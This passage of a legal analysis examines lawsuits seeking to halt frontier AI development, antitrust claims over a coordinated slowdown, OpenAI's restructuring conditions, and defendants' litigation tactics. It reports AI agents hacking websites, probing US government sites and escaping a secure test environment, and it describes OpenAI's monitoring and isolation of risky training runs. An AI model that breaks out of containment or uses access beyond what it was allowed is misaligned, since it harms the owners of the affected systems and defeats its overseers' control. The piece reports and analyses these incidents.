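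The nonprofits have to rely mostly on public nuisance law to challenge self-improvement and superintelligence. Their most encouraging precedent is *People v. Gold Run* (1884), in which the California Supreme Court stopped a mining company from washing debris into a river, although the practice was lawful in itself and important to the state's economy. The order, and a similar federal one that year, badly damaged the hydraulic mining industry. But the debris had been filling riverbeds and burying farmland for years, so the court did not have to predict the harm.

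California judges can also decline to apply the unfair-competition statute when a case would require them to decide complicated economic policy. A state appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), which concerned how health plans pay intermediaries. The developers can add that California's legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose reporting requirements instead of a ban. I expect this argument to persuade many judges, though a law doesn't expressly permit conduct just by not banning it.

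Florida doesn't need to show a loss, but its motion is weak in another way because it strays from the main subject of the lawsuit. Florida sued in June mostly over what ChatGPT told people, including dangerous medical advice and help with planning killings, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy-rights group. Much of the motion is about AI agents that hacked websites, and the best-known attack came a month after the suit began. OpenAI can object that a temporary order should protect the claims in the complaint, so Florida may have to amend its complaint.

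Distance is a problem for Florida too, because OpenAI trains its models elsewhere. The US Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state can't punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. A Florida judge could more easily stop OpenAI from offering an unchecked model to Floridians than stop it from training one. The nonprofits mostly avoid this problem by suing in the state where most of the defendants have their headquarters.

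### Future harm and the cost of a halt

Courts are reluctant to stop an activity because of a disaster that might never happen. In 2008 two men sued the American government in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole. A federal appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no right to sue, and added that the government didn't control the machine.

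In 1984 the Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group, persuaded a federal judge to block a University of California field test of genetically engineered bacteria meant to protect potatoes from frost. A federal agency had approved the test without properly studying its environmental effects. The appeals court kept the order against that test but lifted a broader ban on approving similar ones. The test went ahead in 1987, about three years after the judge blocked it. The court could delay it only because the researchers needed an agency's approval, and developers don't need any American agency's approval to train an AI model.

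Florida and the nonprofits have much better evidence than the collider's opponents had, because AI agents have already broken into other people's systems. But the damage so far is modest. Walker and Lotz reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a case in which agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online.

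Judge Richard Posner's formula in *American Hospital Supply* (1986) helps to show what a temporary halt would require. A judge should grant a temporary injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of eventually winning, *H*ₚ is the harm if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *H*_d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Courts in Florida and California don't use this formula, though California judges also weigh the chance of success against the harm on each side.

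Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning and that a halt until trial would cost the developers $50 billion. The halt would have to prevent more than $450 billion of expected harm. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the halt would need to reduce the chance of one occurring before the trial ended by at least 4.5 percentage points. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", but that estimate covers AI's whole future, not just the next year or two.

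An order to contain models properly is much easier to justify. If it cost $1 billion and the plaintiffs had an even chance of winning, it would need to prevent only about $1 billion of harm.

California also generally requires a private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The judge sets the amount, but the four nonprofits could not cover even a small part of what a halt would cost five of the world's richest companies. They could avoid the bond by waiting for a final judgment, which might take years. Florida is in a stronger position because a judge can excuse the state from posting a bond, and Florida appeals courts have often presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce its laws.

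The public interest is harder to assess. A halt would delay any benefits from the new models, and it would prevent less harm if developers not bound by the order, such as those in China, kept building theirs.

### Free speech and federal law

A developer can argue that a model's answers are speech and that banning the model's training is like banning a book before anyone has written it. American courts are very suspicious of orders that block speech in advance. Plaintiffs can reply that they want to stop hacking and unsafe experiments, regardless of the content of the model's answers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

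On that reasoning, Florida's request for guardrails on development is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than its complaint about first-person language, which directly concerns a chatbot's words. Its request to stop false safety claims is less vulnerable still, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

Preemption is a weak defence for now, because no federal statute governs the training of frontier models. Developers might instead argue that a state-ordered halt would interfere with foreign policy. Condon reported that in September, days after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Supreme Court struck down a California insurance law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) because it conflicted with presidential agreements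 with other countries, but a remark to reporters has much less legal weight than an agreement.

### Could a judge define and supervise a halt?

A ban on "more capable" models would be hard to define. A limit on computing power would miss models that improve through better methods. A limit based on test scores would be worse, because nobody knows how well a model will score until someone has trained it.

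A developer can pause some training and continue the rest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered only OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs to study how the models behaved. A judge who banned "new models" would have to decide whether such smaller runs, which might make later models safer, could continue.

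A workable order might include precautions like those described in the same document. OpenAI said it now isolated risky experiments from the internet and monitored every reinforcement-learning run in which its stronger models used tools. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These precautions are expensive, but an outside expert could check them from the company's logs. American judges have used expert monitors to oversee prisons and police departments for years.

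The plaintiffs' best case is for a narrower order than the one they have requested. It would forbid high-risk training unless an independent expert confirms that the company's own precautions are in place. To support it, the plaintiffs can show actual break-ins, warnings from the people in charge, and that the company has already been able to pause. The developers' best reply is that they are already paying for these precautions and that elected legislators should decide whether to require more, but this is less convincing because OpenAI's precautions did not work the first time.

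### Did a lawsuit cause OpenAI's pauses?

In November, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused training after Florida's filing, and Bot Mutiny repeated the claim. If "filing" means the September motion, reports from the time show that the pause came first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI |
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; OpenAI begins pausing some of its research |
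| 18 August | OpenAI describes its two-week training pause and says its largest run is still on hold |
| 19–20 September | OpenAI's agents escape a secure test environment again |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| 28 September | Florida asks for the injunction |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported the September escape and the pause on 26 September, two days before Florida filed its motion. Condon's report from the same day says OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Walker and Lotz, writing about the motion on the day Florida filed it, described the pause as already announced.

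OpenAI may have stopped training several days before it said so. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause would have begun around 20 September, the weekend of the escape. By that account, OpenAI restarted three days after Florida asked a judge to stop it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier-model training.

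The security failures are enough to explain both pauses. Florida's June lawsuit came before both pauses, and a company already in court has more to lose from another accident. But that suit was mainly about ChatGPT's users, and in its August explanation, OpenAI mentioned only the Hugging Face attack, the hacking ability of its upcoming Astra model and its rapid research progress.

Both sides in the Florida case can cite the resumption. OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the problem without a court order. Florida can answer that OpenAI said much the same in August, and that its agents escaped again a month later.

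### The lawsuit against slowing down

The four subscribers who sued in September allege that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI progress. American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own, but competitors who agree to hold back their products can be liable to customers. Good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for avoiding competition.

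The subscribers' main problem will probably be proving that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were behaving differently. OpenAI had slowed down, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, but antitrust law generally protects companies that publicly ask the government to regulate them.

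The subscribers and the nonprofits put conflicting pressure on the same companies. If a developer races ahead, the nonprofits can use that as evidence against it, but if it coordinates a pause with its rivals, the subscribers can do the same. Slowing down alone carries the least legal risk under both kinds of lawsuit, but it is also the course most likely to make a company lose its customers.

A court-ordered halt would largely remove this conflict, because obeying a judge is not an agreement with a competitor. If the developers instead settled the nonprofits' suit by promising one another to release models more slowly, customers could challenge that promise as well. The developers could reduce that risk by each agreeing separately to specific safety measures, without any limit on how fast they release models.

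### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two attorneys general obtained the power to stop OpenAI's releases without winning a lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company that could raise money more easily. Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. That October, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with conditions, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement with the company.

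The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, including stopping the release of a model that the company would otherwise be free to release. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance, and it promised California to stay in the state.

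These conditions avoid most of the obstacles facing lawsuits that seek to halt development. OpenAI accepted them, so it would struggle to argue that they violate its free speech, and nobody has to prove that a disaster is imminent. They also apply to the company itself, so a decision to hold back a model could affect users everywhere.

But these conditions are harder to enforce than an injunction. Breaking them is not contempt of court, and an attorney general who thought OpenAI had broken them would first have to sue. The public can't enforce them. The committee's members are directors of OpenAI's own foundation, whereas Florida wants independent guardrails. The conditions also refer to stopping a release, which doesn't clearly include stopping the training before it. OpenAI didn't mention the committee in its August account of its slowdown, so it is unclear whether the committee had any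 part in the decision.

The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI needed them not to object, much as the oil developer in Surrey needed a permit. None of the other four companies in the nonprofits' suit began as a charity that needed permission to restructure. But the nonprofits also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, so a judge who ruled for them could give orders directly to the foundation, whose committee can already stop a release.

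## How do defendants fight back?

For forty years, tobacco companies defeated smokers' lawsuits mainly by making each case too expensive to finish. AI developers can use this tactic against a bereaved family, but it is unlikely to work against a state government or the *New York Times*. They can also settle before a court sets a precedent, target campaigners, lobby for legal protection, or leave someone else to pay. In other industries, new laws have given defendants the most protection, though legislators have often refused to pass them.

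### Outlasting the plaintiffs

The cigarette makers contested every motion, questioned smokers' relatives and neighbours at length, and refused to pay anyone. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money. The law firm that had represented Rose Cipollone's family asked to drop another smoker's case because it cost too much. A federal judge quoted the memo when refusing the request in *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1993).

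This policy worked only as long as the plaintiffs ran out of money first. About 60 law firms funded the *Castano* class action, each contributing $100,000 a year. That suit failed too, but the states then sued, with public authority and lawyers willing to wait for a share of the winnings. By then the companies' long refusal to settle had left them facing dozens of governments at once.

Oil companies have relied more on procedure. The dispute over which court should hear Boulder's case took five years, and none of the governments' climate suits has reached trial. Delay helps an oil company more than an AI developer, because the oil company can keep selling the same product while the case is pending. But AI models change so quickly that even a short delay can leave a plaintiff arguing about a model the developer has already retired.

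The copyright plaintiffs can afford a long fight. The *New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. In July 2026 the paper and 16 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court to punish it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two months earlier, the magistrate judge in the same litigation had ordered OpenAI to hand over testimony that its leaders gave in Elon Musk's separate suit over its charitable mission (MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026)). Evidence from one case can help plaintiffs in another, as it did in the tobacco litigation, which makes it harder for defendants to exhaust plaintiffs one at a time.

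### Settling before a precedent

A company that faces many similar suits can settle with the plaintiffs who would probably win and take the weaker cases to judgment, so that the precedents favour it. The law professor Marc Galanter described this advantage in 1974, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. The families cannot do this, because each has only one case.

Character.AI and Google settled privately with Megan Garcia and other families before a jury or an appeals court had considered the claims. YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settled before the second social-media trial in Los Angeles. Anthropic's copyright settlement was public, but it also ended an appeal that might have gone badly for the whole industry.

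The tobacco companies did the opposite. They all refused to settle until 1996, when Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, did. The next year it admitted that smoking causes cancer and agreed to give the states internal documents about its larger rivals. AI developers could face the same problem, since a small one that can't afford a trial might trade documents or testimony for a cheaper settlement.

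Private settlements have probably weakened the chatbot campaign more than any ruling. Settling works less well against attorneys general, who usually have to publish their settlements and want credit for changing the product.

### Energy Transfer and Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, the Texas company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline, went beyond defending itself and sued Greenpeace over the 2016–17 protests near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. It first sued in federal court under a racketeering law. A judge dismissed that case in 2019, and a week later the company sued again in a North Dakota state court. Greenpeace International, based in Amsterdam, responded by suing the company in the Netherlands.

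The table draws on KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* (2026). A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is meant to silence critics through the cost of defending it.

| Date | North Dakota | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | | Greenpeace International demands that Energy Transfer drop its suit and pay costs |
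| February–March 2025 | A jury awards Energy Transfer about $667 million | Greenpeace International sues |
| October 2025 | Judge James Gion cuts the award to $345 million | |
| Spring 2026 | The state's supreme court calls for limits on the Dutch suit | |
| June 2026 | | The court rejects Energy Transfer's objection to its jurisdiction |
| August 2026 | Gion orders Greenpeace International to withdraw some of its Dutch claims | |
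| November 2026 | Gion refuses a new trial, and Greenpeace says it will appeal | The case is pending |

Energy Transfer says a unanimous jury found Greenpeace responsible for the harm it caused. The jurors decided that the group had incited illegal acts and published false statements, which the First Amendment doesn't fully protect. Greenpeace says the trial was unfair because the local economy depends on energy and many residents had bad memories of the protests. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace’s rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026), a committee of lawyers and scholars that watched the whole trial agreed with Greenpeace. The committee was hardly neutral. One member was Steven Donziger, who had won a $9.5 billion judgment against Chevron in Ecuador. A New York judge found in 2014 that he had obtained it by fraud.

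The Dutch case shows that campaigners can use a second jurisdiction for defence as well as attack. The EU's 2024 anti-SLAPP directive lets people in Europe seek compensation at home for abusive suits brought elsewhere, and lets European courts refuse to enforce the resulting judgments. For now the directive helps Greenpeace less than it hoped, because the Amsterdam court held that the relevant parts don't yet have effect in Dutch law, as Greenpeace International (2026) acknowledges. The case will go ahead under ordinary Dutch law instead.

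Gion's August order also bars Greenpeace International from arguing in Amsterdam that the North Dakota case had no legal foundation, or seeking money that would offset the verdict. It can still sue over the failed federal case and over alleged defamation outside court. The order doesn't bind the Dutch judges, but Greenpeace International must obey it to avoid penalties in North Dakota.

Greenpeace says it can't pay the $345 million, so the suit has already done more to weaken a campaign than anything the tobacco companies did to their critics. An AI developer would find it hard to bring a similar suit against people who take it to court. The verdict concerned protests and public statements, and American law protects people much more strongly when they bring a lawsuit. North Dakota also has no anti-SLAPP law. California, where most developers are based, has one that lets a defendant ask a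 judge to dismiss such a suit early and make the company pay the legal fees.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has used its case against Musk to demand documents from its critics, though it has not sued them. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company had received subpoenas in the case, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and people outside a case can receive one.

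Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI-policy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, the state's bill on frontier AI. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces a statement in which Calvin accused OpenAI of using an unrelated case to intimidate the bill's supporters. The Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, said its subpoena covered all its communications with journalists and lawmakers about the company.

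*OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, published by The Decoder, reports a different account from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He added that sheriff's deputies routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

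Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode whether Musk had funded it, but not asking for messages to legislators about a bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. A magistrate judge had already told OpenAI in August 2025 that some of its questions about Musk's bid to buy the company, and Meta's possible part in it, would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

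Calvin said that Encode objected to the demand and that OpenAI never replied. SB 53 became law in September 2025, before most people had heard of the subpoenas. The publicity then hurt OpenAI, and even its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the tactic. Still, answering a subpoena means hiring a lawyer, and a group with a few employees will remember that expense the next time it considers criticising the company.

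### Asking for immunity

A statute can end hundreds of lawsuits at once. In 2005, Congress barred most suits against gun manufacturers over crimes committed with their products, and courts then dismissed several cities' public-nuisance cases. In 2025, 16 Republican attorneys general suggested similar protection for energy companies, and legislators in Utah and Oklahoma have since proposed state versions. A Utah law can't stop a suit in Colorado, so the companies need Congress or the Supreme Court to block suits nationwide.

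AI developers have asked for less protection, and they disagree with one another. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill in 2025 that would protect developers from some claims when a doctor, lawyer or other professional used their model, if they published certain information about it. In 2026 OpenAI supported, and Anthropic opposed, an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

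Political money linked to OpenAI and Anthropic also supports different sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who want a single, light national standard for AI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards.

Public Citizen, which is suing both companies, accuses the industry of warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while paying lobbyists to block binding rules (Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*). That is unfair to Anthropic, which supported SB 53. But a company can support regulation to protect itself, as earlier defendants did. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and smaller rivals complained that the law's advertising limits would preserve Philip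 Morris's lead. In 2017 ExxonMobil joined a campaign for a carbon tax whose original plan would also have ended lawsuits against emitters.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered too burdensome, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other state (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025)).

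The order didn't cancel any of those laws. Only Congress or a court can do that, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) pointed out. The order's main result in court came in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced the law the next month, although its legislators had already been trying to rewrite it for a year. The order seems to have discouraged few legislators elsewhere, since states introduced more AI bills in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

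The order targets statutes about AI and doesn't affect most of the lawsuits. Florida and the other eight states are suing OpenAI mainly under consumer-protection laws that apply to every business, and the families rely on negligence and product liability. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but keep child-safety rules in place.

The Justice Department can still help a developer in a private suit by other means. It filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the news publishers' copyright case (Hurowitz (2026), *Trump Admin Tells Court*). The brief addressed federal copyright law, and the judge is free to reject its argument. By November the department had also created a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI (Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*), so it isn't simply on the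 industry's side.

Federal action against a state can also provoke the lawsuit it was meant to prevent. In April 2025 the Justice Department sued Hawaii to stop it from suing oil companies over climate change, and Hawaii sued the companies the next day.

An act of Congress would be a much greater threat to the AI suits, and its wording could decide how many survive. The 1969 cigarette-labelling law barred state "requirements" about smoking and health in advertising, and in *Cipollone* (1992) the Supreme Court held that this covered some claims for damages. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a boating law that overrode any state "law or regulation" did not bar such claims. A federal AI law that barred state "requirements" could therefore block many families' suits without mentioning lawsuits.

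Congress has so far been unwilling to grant AI developers immunity. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Immunity has been hardest to get when legislators can picture the victims, and the victims in the chatbot cases include teenagers whose parents testify in person.

### Leaving someone else to pay

Insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risk before developers could pass much of it to them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Oil companies have faced similar exclusions. The fuel retailer Aloha Petroleum wanted its insurer to pay for its defence against climate suits, but Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that greenhouse gases were pollutants, which the company's policies excluded.

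Without insurance, a rich developer has to pay for its own mistakes, which should make it more careful. It may also have to cover its customers' risks. A hospital whose insurance policy excludes AI may refuse to use a model unless the developer offers an indemnity, a promise to cover claims against the hospital. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic already offer many business customers an indemnity against copyright claims. Contracts can also require a business customer to indemnify the developer for misuse. Neither kind of indemnity stops an injured person who didn't sign the contract from suing both companies.

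Bankruptcy can also take money away from injured people. In 2017 three Californian local governments sued the coal producer Peabody over climate change, months after it emerged from bankruptcy. The courts held that the bankruptcy had wiped out their claims. Canada's cigarette makers used creditor protection to freeze every claim for six years.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible litigation among its reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Judge Brendan Shannon still had to approve the sale.

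| | What bankruptcy does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private claims | Halts suits against the company; successful claimants share what is left with other creditors | Frozen |
| States' suits | Lets them continue, but the states can't collect money outside the bankruptcy | States have reserved their rights |
| User data | Allows a sale, with extra checks if it would break the company's privacy policy | Adults' data goes to the buyer; under-18s' accounts and data don't |
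| The service | Lets it run during the case and under a new owner | Still running |

The winning bid suggests how much an injured user could recover. Kaley, the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles social-media trial, won $6 million from Meta and YouTube. The bid would cover about five awards of that size if none of it went to lenders or bankruptcy lawyers, who usually get paid first. Buyers in these sales also normally take the assets free of old claims, so a family could not sue the new owner over a death before the sale.

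Google is a much better target than Character.AI. It was a defendant in Garcia's case, and Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't automatically stop suits against other companies. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), which concerned the owners of an opioid maker, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan can't protect anyone who isn't bankrupt from claimants who haven't agreed to the plan.

The fight over user data showed that states can still get part of what they want. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, along with 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked for an independent ombudsman to advise on the sale. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company said its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, and that on 30 October Shannon encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. By November, 41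 states and Washington opposed the sale of the data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). They pointed out that a chatbot posing as a therapist had promised a tester complete privacy. Children's data was excluded from the sale, which met part of their objection.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to go further and hold back the models until it knew whether the company had built them from data it had no right to use. The concern is sensible because removing a child's chats from a database doesn't remove what a model learned from them. The new owner will also have to decide whether to keep Character.AI's voluntary ban on open-ended chat for under-18s.

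Lawsuits may have helped put the company out of business, but its product will probably remain available. OpenAI and Google are too valuable to choose to close because of any claim they have faced so far.

### What developers tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious legal risks. Meta warned in its January 2026 results that the upcoming social-media trials might lead to a material loss, and its annual report listed forced product changes among the possible outcomes of litigation. Both the loss and the product changes came within eight months. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that insurers might be unable to cover the harm its systems could cause.

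These warnings are weak evidence of what managers expect. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers include nearly everything. Money set aside for lawsuits is better evidence, because American accounting rules require a company to record a loss only when it is probable and the company can estimate it. SpaceX has set aside money for the Grok suits and other litigation, which suggests that it expects to pay something.

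Disclosures can also help the other side, and the four nonprofits have already used Anthropic's warning about insurance against it.

### Writing less down

Defendants have seen documents decide earlier cases, so they have tried to leave fewer behind. Cigarette makers sent sensitive research through their lawyers so they could call it confidential legal advice. In 1985 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson proposed shipping damaging scientific papers abroad as "deadwood" and told staff not to make notes about it. In 2002 an Australian judge threw out British American Tobacco's whole defence against a dying smoker because the company had destroyed documents. The company won on appeal, but the case made its record-keeping notorious.

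At least one frontier developer, Google, has already learned the same habit from antitrust cases. It let employees' internal chats delete automatically after 24 hours, even when it had a legal duty to keep evidence. In *Epic Games v. Google* (2023), the judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost.

In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over in-house lawyers' messages about why it had deleted data from a library of pirated books, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported. The judge thought the messages could help show that OpenAI had infringed copyright deliberately, which would increase the damages.

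Courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but they can do little about a test it never ran or a concern an engineer raised only in conversation. This missing information is the more serious loss for AI safety, because other engineers may need it to prevent an accident. A rule requiring developers to test their models and keep the results would reduce the problem, so campaigners have a reason to want regulation even when they are winning in court.
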